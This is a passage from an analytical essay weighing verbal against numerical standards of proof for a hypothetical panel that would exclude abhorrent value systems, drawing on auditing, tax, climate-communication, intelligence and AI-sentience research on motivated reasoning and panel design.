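In theory, the verbal standard gives her more room to manipulate the result, because she can stretch both the phrase and the odds. If she reads the phrase as 85% and overstates the odds by a factor of 2.1, she can exclude a creed when her honest credence is only 73%. But people may stretch things only as far as they need to get the answer they want, in which case the form of the threshold would hardly matter.

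There is good evidence that people interpret phrases to suit their interests. *Unintended Consequences of Lowering Disclosure Thresholds* (Fanning 2011) describes an experiment by Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) in which auditors had to decide whether a client could "reasonably estimate" a loss. The client always preferred the aggressive way of reporting. Some auditors read that their firm had a high exposure to fines, lawsuits and loss of reputation over the audit, and others read that the exposure was moderate. Auditors in the high-exposure group tended to choose the conservative treatment, while those in the moderate-exposure group tended to choose the aggressive one. Both groups justified their choice by how they interpreted the phrase.

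Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) gave tax professionals a description of a tax question, the relevant guidance, a made-up professional standard and a client who wanted either an aggressive or a cautious return. Those given a vague verbal standard interpreted it to support the client's preference. Those given a stricter numerical standard could not do that, so they interpreted the evidence more generously and reported just as aggressively. Because the two standards differed in strictness as well as form, the experiment does not isolate the effect of using a number.

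The accounting professor Mark Nelson reviewed this work, some of it his own, in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* (2002), and concluded that precise standards restrain people only when the rest of the case doesn't leave them enough room to justify what they want. A panel judging the torment creed would have plenty of room, because it would be relying on old texts and predictions about people who have not yet left for their galaxies.

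A later experiment with 88 tax preparers gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Beck (1998), in *An Analysis of the Impact of a Contingent Fee*, gave them a case about travel and entertainment expenses, some deductible, some plainly not and some ambiguous. About half were given professional reporting standards, which made no significant difference to what they claimed. Preparers who claimed more aggressively also rated the deduction as more likely to survive an audit. This could be motivated reasoning, but people who honestly think a deduction will survive are also more likely to claim it. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the standards.

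The best case for numbers comes from Piercey (2009), *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*. Earlier research had mostly found that people judge probabilities about equally well in words and in numbers. Piercey predicted that words would produce more bias when people want a particular answer, because someone who has called a bad outcome "somewhat possible" can claim after it happens that the phrase meant quite a high chance. An experiment in an accounting setting supported the prediction. Verbal assessments were more biased than numerical ones, yet people thought the verbal ones easier to justify.

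Cuccia's team changed the form of the threshold and found that the bias moved to how people judged the evidence. Piercey changed the form in which people reported their own assessments and found less bias when they used numbers. If both results hold for exclusion, a 95% threshold would do little if panel members only said they were "very sure" it had been met. Any benefit would come mainly from having each member state her own credence as a number.

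A numerical standard is also harder to manipulate if the judge must state her credence in each claim separately. For the judge whose credences in the four claims against the torment creed multiplied to about 83%, raising the moral claim, which nobody can check, from 97% to 100% only brings the total to about 86%. To pass 95% she has to inflate her credences in the factual claims as well, for example by putting all four claims at 99%, and practice questions with known answers might already have shown that she tends to do this. If she gives only an overall figure, her colleagues can't tell which credence she inflated.

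Credences also drift towards what a senior colleague wants. Fanning describes an experiment by Wilks (2002) in which auditors rated twenty pieces of evidence about whether a client could stay in business. Some knew beforehand whether the partner in charge thought earlier teams had been too optimistic or too pessimistic. Others learned this only after rating the evidence. Those who knew beforehand gave ratings and verdicts closer to the partner's view. A panel could guard against this by having its members write down their credences before the chair speaks.

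Making judges explain themselves may backfire as a safeguard. Kadous and colleagues (2003) required auditors to assess the quality of the available accounting methods before choosing one. This made the auditors more willing to accept the client's aggressive method, although regulators had expected it to make them more independent.

### Redrawing the criterion or the creed

As with "heinous" murders, a judge can stretch "abhorrent" to cover the statue-builders whether the threshold is in words or numbers. An exact criterion for what counts as abhorrent restrains her more. In an experiment by Trompeter (1994), which Nelson reviews, audit partners were more likely to let a client inflate its income when the accounting standard made the client's position wrong but arguable than when the standard clearly ruled it out.

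Conflicting precedents can also loosen a criterion. Salterio and Koonce (1997) found that auditors held clients to the accounting treatment the precedents supported when the precedents agreed, but tended to let the client choose when they were mixed. A panel's early decisions might therefore restrain later judges only as long as those decisions were consistent.

Adherents of an abhorrent value system can avoid exclusion by splitting into sects. Suppose the torment creed breaks into ten sects, each claiming to hold the gentler reading, and the panel is 80% sure that any given sect is lying. Under a 95% rule, it must admit all ten. If its doubts about the sects are independent, it expects eight of them to create suffering beings, and the chance that none will is about one in ten million. "Beyond reasonable doubt" has the same problem when the panel applies it to each sect separately, but judges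 who suspect a ruse could quietly read the phrase less strictly. This vagueness would help them reach a better decision if the ruse were real, but it would also let them exclude sects over a ruse they had only imagined.

Either side could benefit from merging groups. A hostile judge could treat everyone who thinks suffering is ever good in itself as one value system, so that the torment creed's texts counted against retributivists as well. The creed's adherents could instead join with harmless groups and apply as a federation, and Fanning's experiment suggests why this might succeed. She gave nonprofessional investors the accounts of an invented drug company and asked how likely it was to lose a large sum in court. When she added three weak lawsuits to one serious lawsuit, investors with no stake in the company thought a large loss less likely, even though the serious lawsuit was unchanged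 and the company could now lose four cases instead of one. Fanning's explanation is that the weak cases made the whole set resemble litigation that comes to nothing. The federation's harmless members might likewise make the torment creed seem less dangerous.

Whoever drafts the panel's questions has a subtler version of this power. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that when people divide probability among a list of possibilities, their answers lean towards an equal share for each item. The length of the list therefore affects the result. Suppose a judge whose unprompted credence would be 90% leans a quarter of the way towards equal shares:

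- If the form offers "will torment" and "will not", she gives torment 80%.
- If it offers torment and three innocent readings of the creed, she gives torment 74%.
- If it offers three motives for torment and one innocent reading, the three add up to 86%.

A clerk who wanted the creed excluded could shift the stated probability 12 points in that direction through the layout of a form. Fox and Clemen studied stated probabilities, so it is less clear how much the layout would sway a judge who never put a figure on her belief, but nobody would see any effect it had.

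### Claimants who plan around a rule

Clients who know exactly where a line is can arrange their affairs to stay on the right side of it. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 audit managers and partners, who described 515 attempts by clients to manage earnings, meaning to report profits in a way that suited the managers. They counted a standard as precise if it contained a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or banned the treatment in question. They also recorded whether the client had rearranged a real transaction, for example by changing its timing, or had only made a convenient judgement about it. This is how often the auditors made the client correct the accounts:

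| | Client made a convenient judgement | Client rearranged the transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise standard | 39% of 292 attempts | 33% of 21 attempts |
| Precise standard | 62% of 156 attempts | 15% of 46 attempts |

Precise standards helped auditors against clients who had not planned ahead, often because those clients seemed not to know the rule, but were almost useless against clients who had. Auditors were reluctant to argue that a transaction followed the letter of a standard but defeated its purpose, even when the standard included a warning that its criteria did not apply in all circumstances. Clients rearranged transactions in 23% of the attempts under precise standards and 7% of those under imprecise ones, presumably because rearranging costs money and only a precise standard guaranteed that it would work.

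Overall, auditors corrected 51% of attempts under precise standards and 39% under imprecise ones, which favors precision. But the survey included only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it leaves out the well-hidden ones and those that vague standards deterred clients from making.

An American rule on leases shows how companies can rearrange transactions to avoid a numerical threshold. Under a 1976 accounting standard, a company that rented something for at least 75% of its useful life had to treat the lease much like a purchase, with the debt on its balance sheet. For a building with 40 years of useful life left, a 30-year lease met this test and a 29-year lease did not. Imhoff and Thomas (1988) found that companies that had relied heavily on leases treated like purchases then cut them significantly and took on more of the leases that were not.

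Company profits show a similar pattern around a different number, the forecast that stock market analysts publish beforehand. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, cites a study by Cheng and Warfield (2005), which found that managers with a lot of their wealth in company stock were more likely than others to report earnings that just met or beat the forecast. When such incentives were consistently high, managers were also less likely to beat it by a wide margin. *Do Analysts Remove Earnings Management When Forecasting Earnings?* (Porter, 2006) attributes the lopsided distribution of the differences between forecasts and results to managers' "last minute" manipulation. Results bunched at or just above the forecast because investors cared about it, even though no regulator had set it as a threshold.

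For value systems, these findings bear more on the abhorrence criterion than on the standard of proof, because the torment creed cannot arrange for judges to be exactly 94% sure in the way that a company can set the length of a lease. It could, however, plan around an exact criterion. If the rule excludes anyone who "would create beings in order to make them suffer", the creed could say that it will create miners for its asteroids and that their agony will be a regrettable side effect. With a vaguer criterion, it would be less sure that this would work.

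A numerical standard of proof helps adherents somewhat, because they know how much doubt they have to create. Under a 95% rule, they must leave the panel slightly more than 5% unsure, and one convincing defector who swears that the texts are allegorical might be enough. Under "beyond reasonable doubt", they would have to guess how much doubt they needed, and cautious adherents might feel they had to do more.

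Several experiments suggest that vague standards restrain people who will have to defend their choices. Hunter and colleagues report that Agoglia and colleagues (2011) asked people who prepare company accounts to classify a lease, and that those given a less precise standard reported less aggressively. Agoglia and colleagues' explanation was that preparers worried about justifying themselves to regulators without an exact rule to point to. Psaros and Trotman (2004) found a marginal difference in the same direction.

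Peytcheva (2018) showed people a picture that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, and gave them a financial incentive to say "rabbit". When the picture was fairly clear, it made no difference whether their guidelines were exact or general. When it was ambiguous, people with general guidelines were less likely to say "rabbit" than people with exact ones.

Hunter and colleagues found that the effect of precision depends on what people are trying to gain. They gave 135 experienced preparers, more than half of them chief financial officers, a lease to classify under a more or less precise standard. Those with the more precise standard made more choices that raised current profits when their incentives rewarded short-term results, as in earlier studies, but fewer when their incentives rewarded long-term results. So to tell whether an exact criterion would invite more evasion by the torment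 creed, we would need to know what its adherents wanted and when.

In the experiments, auditors let more through under vague standards, while preparers often attempted less. Vague wording leaves both groups more room for interpretation, but only preparers have to worry that an auditor or regulator will interpret it against them. Panel members would judge other people's claims, as auditors do, and the creed's adherents would make claims for others to judge, as preparers do. Vague wording would therefore probably make the adherents more careful and the panel less careful.

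### What colleagues can detect and contest

The judge who reads "beyond reasonable doubt" as 85% leaves almost no record of it. A colleague can't prove her reading wrong, because federal judges assign the phrase such different percentages. If she is criticized later, she can redefine the phrase, as Piercey's participants did with theirs.

An overstated credence is also hard to catch from the figure alone. A factor of 2.1 in the odds is well within the range of honest disagreement, since two judges who start at 50% and 10% differ by a factor of nine. But her colleagues can question the figure by asking which text took her from even odds to 19 to 1, and whether that text is really so unlikely to come from a harmless creed.

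Studies of disputes between auditors and clients suggest that outsiders are more willing to support an objector when the rule is clear. Knapp (1987) asked members of corporate audit committees, who oversee a company's accounts, to take sides in such disputes. They were less likely to support the auditor when the question was a matter of judgement, such as whether a sum was large enough to matter, than when a rule plainly required disclosure. Gibbins and colleagues (2001) surveyed 93 audit partners and found that unambiguous standards strengthened the auditor in negotiations. Both findings concern clear rules in general, and a number is only one way to make a rule clear.

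Vague rules may also make it easier to win an argument by citing common practice. In an experiment with 191 managers, Boyle compared auditors who defended proposed corrections by professional judgement with auditors who cited industry norms. Managers working under a rules-based standard disregarded the type of justification and looked at the accounting itself. Under a more principles-based standard, managers viewed the audit more favourably when the auditor cited industry norms. A judge who says "every panel before us has treated such creeds as abhorrent" might similarly be more persuasive when the rule is vague.

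Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey how likely something is, and that numerical probabilities do the opposite. If a judge says "it is almost certain", her colleagues learn that she wants the creed excluded. If she says "90%", they learn how far she is from the threshold, which they need to know to challenge her.

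A stated threshold also allows a statistical check, because credences bunched just past it would look suspicious. Suppose nine judges assess five creeds and record 45 credences. Ten are within two points of the threshold, and nine of those favour exclusion. If honest credences near the threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that lopsided in favour of exclusion would happen only about 1% of the time. The check works better if the threshold is not a round number. People naturally say "95%", so many 95s under a 95% rule may be honest, whereas a run of 93s and 94s under a 93% rule would be odd. A judge could evade the check by saying 97%, but would then have to defend a stronger claim.

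Consulting others protects less against manipulation than it seems to. Kennedy and colleagues (1997) found that auditors thought their choices were easier to justify if they had consulted another partner, whether or not they followed the partner's advice. A judge who had discussed the torment creed with everyone on the panel might likewise find her inflated 95% easier to justify.

Adjusting the criterion or the boundary is usually easier to spot, because the panel has to write down what it is excluding. An opponent can point out that the judge's reading of "abhorrent" would also cover retributivists, or that the ten sects share a treasury. Concealment by the adherents is the hardest kind of manipulation to uncover before they receive their galaxies.

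### How far accountants resemble moral judges

Fanning points out that in most of the research on auditors and tax professionals, the conclusion they prefer is usually also the one that pays. Their behaviour may therefore be a calculated response to money rather than a bias. If so, it would tell us little about a judge with no financial interest in the verdict.

Hales (2007) assigned people to invest either in a company's success or in its failure, then paid them to forecast its earnings as accurately as they could. They still tended to agree with information that suggested they would profit and to disagree with information that suggested they would lose money. The bias also appears outside finance. Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave people a fictitious medical test. Those led to believe they had an enzyme deficiency took longer to accept the result, were more likely to repeat the test, and rated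 it as less accurate. A judge appalled by the torment creed would probably also be more sceptical of evidence for it than of evidence against it.

Panel members might also have material interests. If they came from the groups that would divide up an excluded creed's galaxies, their group could gain a galaxy by excluding it, and this could influence them as a large client can influence an accountant. Reckers and colleagues (1991), in an experiment Beck describes, found that tax specialists took more favourable positions for a client worth $360,000 to the firm than for one worth $180,000.

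It is less clear whether choosing judges for their moral seriousness would help. *The aggressiveness of tax professional reporting* (2013) found that tax professionals with higher levels of moral reasoning reported less aggressively. Client pressure had no effect, contrary to earlier work, possibly because the profession was under intense public scrutiny at the time. But the tax professionals' scruples worked against the temptation to help a client, whereas the moral convictions of a judge on an exclusion panel could tempt her to inflate a credence, since she may believe that she is saving billions of beings from agony.

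Accountants may also have unusual personalities. Stetson reports that 70.5% of accounting professionals are "Thinkers" on a personality classification, compared with 40.2% of Americans, and suggests that this may make them readier to approve an inappropriate transaction when a rule technically allows it. Personality types are a weak basis for predicting decisions, but lawyers and philosophers may share this respect for technicalities, and a panel would probably include both.

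The most important difference is that someone checks accountants' work, while an exclusion panel may have no court above it. Nelson concluded that imprecise standards restrain aggressive reporting when regulators also enforce them vigorously, so that people fear the consequences of stretching the words. Panel members without that fear could read a vague phrase as they liked, so the experiments that favour vague standards give little reason to trust the panel with one. Cuccia's result applies more easily to the panel, because it depends only on a judge who wants a particular verdict and evidence loose enough to support it.

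Zhou (2018), in *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, describes motivated reasoning as prevalent in auditing practice and the evidence on how to reduce it as limited. Researchers could test the problem more directly for value systems, at modest cost, by giving volunteers a file on a repellent creed and another on an appealing one, with equally strong evidence in each. Some volunteers would be assigned a phrase as the standard and others a number. If those with the number gave the repellent creed higher credences on the same evidence, they would be doing what Cuccia's tax professionals did.

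## Combining words with numbers

The drafters of an exclusion rule have options besides a bare phrase or a bare number. They could print a percentage beside the phrase, as in "beyond reasonable doubt (at least 95%)". They could keep the phrase without a percentage and rely on a careful procedure for applying it. Or they could drop the shared threshold, have each judge record a credence and written reasons, and require a set majority to exclude a value system. Researchers have tested printed percentages several times, but on readers of climate and intelligence reports. For judging value systems, the other two designs are only proposals.

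### Printing a percentage beside the phrase

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses seven set phrases for how likely its conclusions are. It publishes a table defining them, in which "very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could open the table with a click, and others saw a numerical range in the sentence itself.

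When the sentences had no range in them, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range. Printing the range cut this to 41%. A quarter of the volunteers thought that "very likely" meant less than 70%. The researchers had also put negative phrases in four sentences, so volunteers had to estimate, for example, the probability meant by "very unlikely" in a statement that it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have answered near 90% instead of near 10%. Some of the errors therefore probably came from misreading the negatives, but all the groups read the same sentences, so this does not explain why printing the ranges helped.

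In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of people understood the phrases as the IPCC intended when they had to look up the table, and 40% did when the range was in the sentence. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) added that every sample read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant, and that printed ranges made readings more alike across languages. That consistency would be useful to a panel from many cultures, since "beyond reasonable doubt" comes from English-speaking courts. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations of the IPCC's phrases varied more than British readers' and were further from the official meanings.

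Still, 40% is a low score for people who had the answer in front of them. Budescu told the journalists that readers' own views of how likely the event was may have influenced their answers. A judge who had already made up her mind about the torment creed might let that influence how she reads a printed standard.

Intelligence agencies have a similar system. After the failures that led to the 2003 Iraq war, virtually all of them adopted lists of phrases tied to numerical ranges, according to Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?* The American list, in a directive called ICD 203, defines "very likely" as 80–95%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, tested it on 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. They showed people eight statements from intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of what the authors meant.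 They then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one:

| How people saw the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| In the sentence, after the phrase | 66% |
| In a pop-up, if they moved the mouse over the phrase | 40% |
| In a table, if they clicked a link | 39% |
| Not at all | 32% |

The 66% measures how closely people's ranges matched the official ones, not the share of people who understood the statements. If the official range is 5–20% and someone answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover between them, so the overlap is 53%. Someone who answers 10–15% is entirely within the official range but scores only 33%. By a simpler measure, people's best estimates fell within the official range 82% of the time when the sentences included ranges and 59% of the time when they didn't.

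Fewer than half of the people who could open the table did so, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. So a panel with a numerical standard should put the number in the sentence that its members apply, not in an annex.

Another way to improve agreement is to change the ranges to fit how people already use the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built new ranges from Americans' ordinary usage and checked them against British and Australian readings of the IPCC's sentences. Between 41% and 50% of those readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's own. Part of the gain comes from widening the narrowest ranges so that they include more answers. The new range for "very likely" starts at 65% or 75%, depending on the method.

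This is a sensible way to describe the climate, but it would be a poor way to set a standard for exclusion. Readers need to know what a scientist means by "very likely", but a panel's threshold should depend on how much worse a wrongful exclusion is than a wrongful inclusion. If the panel fitted the number to ordinary usage, it would be answering a moral question with facts about how people use words. Usage also varies, since some members of the public put "beyond reasonable doubt" near 60% and others at 100%. The panel should choose the number first, then look for a phrase that people already place near it.

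A standard also needs a single minimum, not a range. If the rule reads "beyond reasonable doubt (90–95%)", a member who is 92% sure that two creeds are abhorrent can exclude the torment creed and include the one she likes better, just as she could with the phrase alone.

Adding a number also doesn't make the abhorrence criterion any less vague. In the Illinois experiment, people gave "likely" a higher probability when it described the vague "most extreme" hot nights than when it described a 4-metre change in sea level. Budescu and colleagues noted that the two events also differed in other ways, such as severity. But they advised authors to define an event precisely before stating its probability. For a panel, that would mean replacing "abhorrent" with something more precise before debating the 95% figure.

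The phrase and the number can also conflict. Suppose a member is 96% sure that the torment creed fits the criterion, and her remaining doubt comes from a defector she finds believable. She might well call that doubt reasonable, so she would include the creed under the phrase but exclude it under the number. The drafters could say that the number decides. Or they could require both, which would satisfy people who think no probability is enough on its own. But then a member who wanted to spare the creed could call any doubt reasonable, while one who wanted to exclude it would still have to be at least 95% sure.

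No participant in these experiments had to reach a verdict. The closest evidence on verdicts comes from research on numerical jury instructions. Motivated judges can still overstate the evidence to meet a printed number.

### Whether a number looks more rigorous than it is

A common objection to stating probabilities as numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and 1,458 members of the public recruited online. Participants read about invented proposals, such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others that there was a 65% chance. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, the second group should have been more willing to approve the raid,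 or less interested in waiting for more information.

Support among the online participants was 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale when they read numbers instead of phrases. Among the main group of 208 officials it was 0.10 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second group of 199 officials read only the hostage proposal. Their support for it was 5.33 with phrases and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting was 3.14 with phrases and 4.11 with numbers. If a panel reacted in the same way, stating the chances as percentages would make it slightly less willing to exclude a creed and more willing to ask for further evidence.

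However, the extra caution may come partly from how the researchers turned the phrases into numbers. They used 65% for "likely" and 35% for "unlikely", but the people Wintle and colleagues surveyed took these words to mean 75% and 22% on average. In the hostage story, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the site and "unlikely" that the raid would hurt civilians, so the numbers probably made the raid sound less promising and more dangerous than the words did. The experiment is still good evidence against an illusion of rigour, but weaker evidence that numbers in themselves make people careful.

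### Named categories without a number

Philosophers face a similar choice when they discuss which beings deserve moral consideration. Nobody knows for certain whether crabs, insects or future AI systems can have feelings. So philosophers ask how likely it must be that a being has feelings before people are obliged to consider its interests.

In *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023), Jeff Sebo and Robert Long proposed that a being deserves some consideration if, on the evidence, it has at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. They argued that people already accept duties based on small risks, such as the duty not to drive drunk, even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. They also thought that the consideration could be slight when the chance was slight, so a low threshold need not be very demanding.

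Stating a number let them show how they reached it. They listed things that consciousness might require, such as a biological body, estimated the chance that each would rule out AI systems, and combined the estimates, so a critic can dispute any one of them.

But the verdict can depend on differences that nobody can judge. Suppose a being must pass three independent tests for consciousness, and a judge gives it a 10% chance on each. Its overall chance is exactly one in a thousand, so it counts. If she gives it 9% on each, its overall chance falls to about 0.07% and it doesn't count. Few people could say whether their hunch about a theory of consciousness should be 9% or 10%. A panel that required 99.9% certainty before excluding a creed would have the same difficulty with probabilities near 100%.

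Jonathan Birch preferred a named category and set no percentage. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it has feelings and enough is known about it to work out what might harm it. Experts disagree so deeply about what produces feelings that a percentage would mostly reflect which theory its author favoured. They can more easily agree on whether at least one credible theory, with some evidence behind it, implies that the being has feelings. Two experts who put the chance at 2% and 30% could both agree that such a theory exists.

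Birch left the next step, deciding what to do about a sentience candidate, to panels of ordinary citizens advised by experts. He thought weighing a being's possible suffering against the burden of protecting it was a question of values, on which scientists have no special authority. The panels would consider whether a proposed precaution was permissible in principle, adequate, no more than was reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar cases.

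The phrase "realistic possibility" is risky to use without also adopting Birch's explanation of it. Ho and colleagues list it as a standard phrase in Britain's Defence Intelligence, where it means a probability of 25–50%. The old American rule for tax preparers put a "realistic possibility" of success at about one in three. The bottom of the British range is 250 times Sebo and Long's threshold.

The two sides still worked together. In 2024 Birch, Sebo and the philosopher Kristin Andrews launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which finds at least a "realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. Later that year Long and Sebo led a report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, with Birch as a co-author, that used the same phrase about AI systems in the near future. This wording let people who favoured a number and people who distrusted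 one sign the same text. That is useful in a declaration meant to get others to investigate, but a panel on value systems has to reach a verdict, so its members would discover their disagreement at the first difficult case.

A panel could still borrow Birch's method for its factual questions. Its rule might be to include a creed if, on at least one credible reading of its texts that is supported by evidence, its adherents would leave other beings unharmed. The panel would then debate whether the penance reading of the torment creed was credible, without having to estimate its probability. Members would still have to agree on what made a reading credible, and a hostile majority could dismiss every gentle reading as naive.

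The parallel is weakest when it comes to correcting mistakes. If experts overlook an insect, they can add it to the list when better evidence arrives, but an excluded value system may never regain its share of the galaxies. Exclusion also settles the matter, whereas recognising a being as a candidate for moral consideration only begins a discussion of what to do about it. These differences are one reason to want far more certainty for exclusion than Sebo and Long wanted for moral consideration.

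Sebo and Long's threshold could also work against the creed. Suppose its adherents promised to torment only machines, which they said could feel nothing. Under the threshold, the panel would have to count the machines' possible suffering if there was at least a one in a thousand chance that they were conscious, and then decide how much weight such a small chance deserved.

### Recorded credences and a required majority

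The remaining design leaves each judge to apply her own threshold but makes her show it. A five-member panel could work like this:

1. Each member reads the file alone, then writes down her credence and her reasons before anyone else speaks.
2. The members discuss the case. Each then records a final credence and votes to exclude or include.
3. The panel excludes the creed if at least four of the five vote to exclude it.
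4. The panel publishes all the credences, reasons and votes.

Suppose the members judge the torment creed as follows:

| Member | Final credence that the creed deserves exclusion | Own threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 99.5% | 95% | Exclude |
| Ben | 99.5% | 90% | Exclude |
| Cara | 99% | 99.9% | Include |
| Dev | 99% | 95% | Exclude |
| Eve | 80% | 76% | Exclude |

The mean credence is 95.4%. Whether the panel excludes the creed depends on the rule for combining the members' answers:

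| Rule for excluding | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The mean credence is at least 95% | The mean is 95.4% | Exclude |
| Every member is at least 95% sure | Eve is only 80% sure | Include |
| At least four members are at least 95% sure | Four are | Exclude |
| At least four members vote to exclude | Only Cara votes against | Exclude |
| All five members vote to exclude | Cara votes against | Include |

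Both unanimity rules include the creed, but for different reasons. Under a shared 95% threshold, Eve blocks exclusion because she has the most doubt. When members apply their own thresholds, Eve votes to exclude the creed, but Cara blocks exclusion although she is 99% sure. The result under the four-vote rule also depends on thresholds that nobody has agreed on. If Eve's threshold were 90%, she would vote to include, leaving only three votes to exclude, and the creed would get its galaxies even though nobody's credence had changed.

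The mean has problems too. Eve could block exclusion by understating her credence as 77% instead of 80%, which would lower the mean to 94.8%. The mean can also exceed 95% when hardly any member's credence does. If four members are 94% sure and the fifth says 100%, the mean is 95.2%, so one overconfident member gets the creed excluded.

Another way to combine credences is to multiply the five members' odds and take the fifth root. For the panel in the table, this gives about 98.6%, and Eve could block exclusion only by claiming to be less than 1% sure. But this method gives more power to a member who exaggerates how sure she is. If four members are 90% sure, a fifth who claims 99.8% can lift the combined figure above 95%, which is impossible with an ordinary mean. A vote limits exaggeration in both directions, because a member who says 100% counts for no more than one who says 96%.

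Publishing the credences beside the votes also reveals moral disagreements that a verbal standard would hide. Cara votes to include the creed at a credence of 99%, as if wrongly excluding it were more than 99 times as bad as wrongly including it. Eve votes to exclude it at 80%, as if wrongly excluding it were at most 4 times as bad. The panel never had to agree on this ratio, but its members can now see that Cara's is more than 24 times Eve's, and the creed's adherents can ask Eve to defend hers.

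The record would also help catch a member who moved her threshold between cases. If Eve excluded the torment creed at 80% and included the statue-builders at 90%, the difference in stakes might explain it. The same record would be harder to explain if the two creeds were equally dangerous and her friends ran one of them.

The written reasons matter most when one member disagrees with the others, as Eve does. She might have noticed that the word translated as "torment" also means "discipline", in which case the others should probably lower their credences. Or she might read the texts as everyone else does but be less sure that exclusion is ever right. The figure of 80% would be the same in both cases, so the members should record separate credences for the factual claims and for the moral one. They may also need a second round after reading one another's reasons.

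There is direct evidence that asking for numbers can make judgments less accurate, which is a weakness of this design. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked 208 officials and 1,561 online participants for the probability of statements such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered with percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers scored the answers by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so someone who said 90% scored 0.01 if the statement was true and 0.81 if it was false. To compare the groups, they converted both kinds of answer to the same seven values. The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the online participants 11% worse. Other ways of converting the phrases reduced the gap to as little as 6% for officials and 4% for online participants.

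The cause was overconfidence. The officials' answers averaged 26 points from 50% when they gave percentages and 19 points when they chose phrases. Percentages also make it easy to answer 97%, whereas the phrases offered nothing between "very likely" and "almost certainly". This is a serious problem for a panel whose members must say whether they have passed 95%, because answers near the ends of the scale are the most likely to be too extreme.

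Panels may be able to reduce this problem. Most of the gap between percentages and phrases came from the worst performers, and the two did about equally well among people who scored better than the median. Friedman and colleagues also cite research in which an hour of training noticeably reduced overconfidence, and a large study that found real intelligence estimates underconfident overall. At least for factual claims, a panel could use its practice questions to find overconfident members and train or replace them.

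Parts of this design are familiar. Appeal courts publish dissenting opinions and decide by majority, and experiments with auditors support writing down judgements before hearing a senior colleague's view. But appeal judges do not publish credences, and nobody has tested the whole procedure on value systems. Publication might also change what members write, since someone who knows that her own group will read her credence may give the figure the group wants to see. Removing the names would protect her, but outsiders could no longer check whether she had treated two similar value systems alike.
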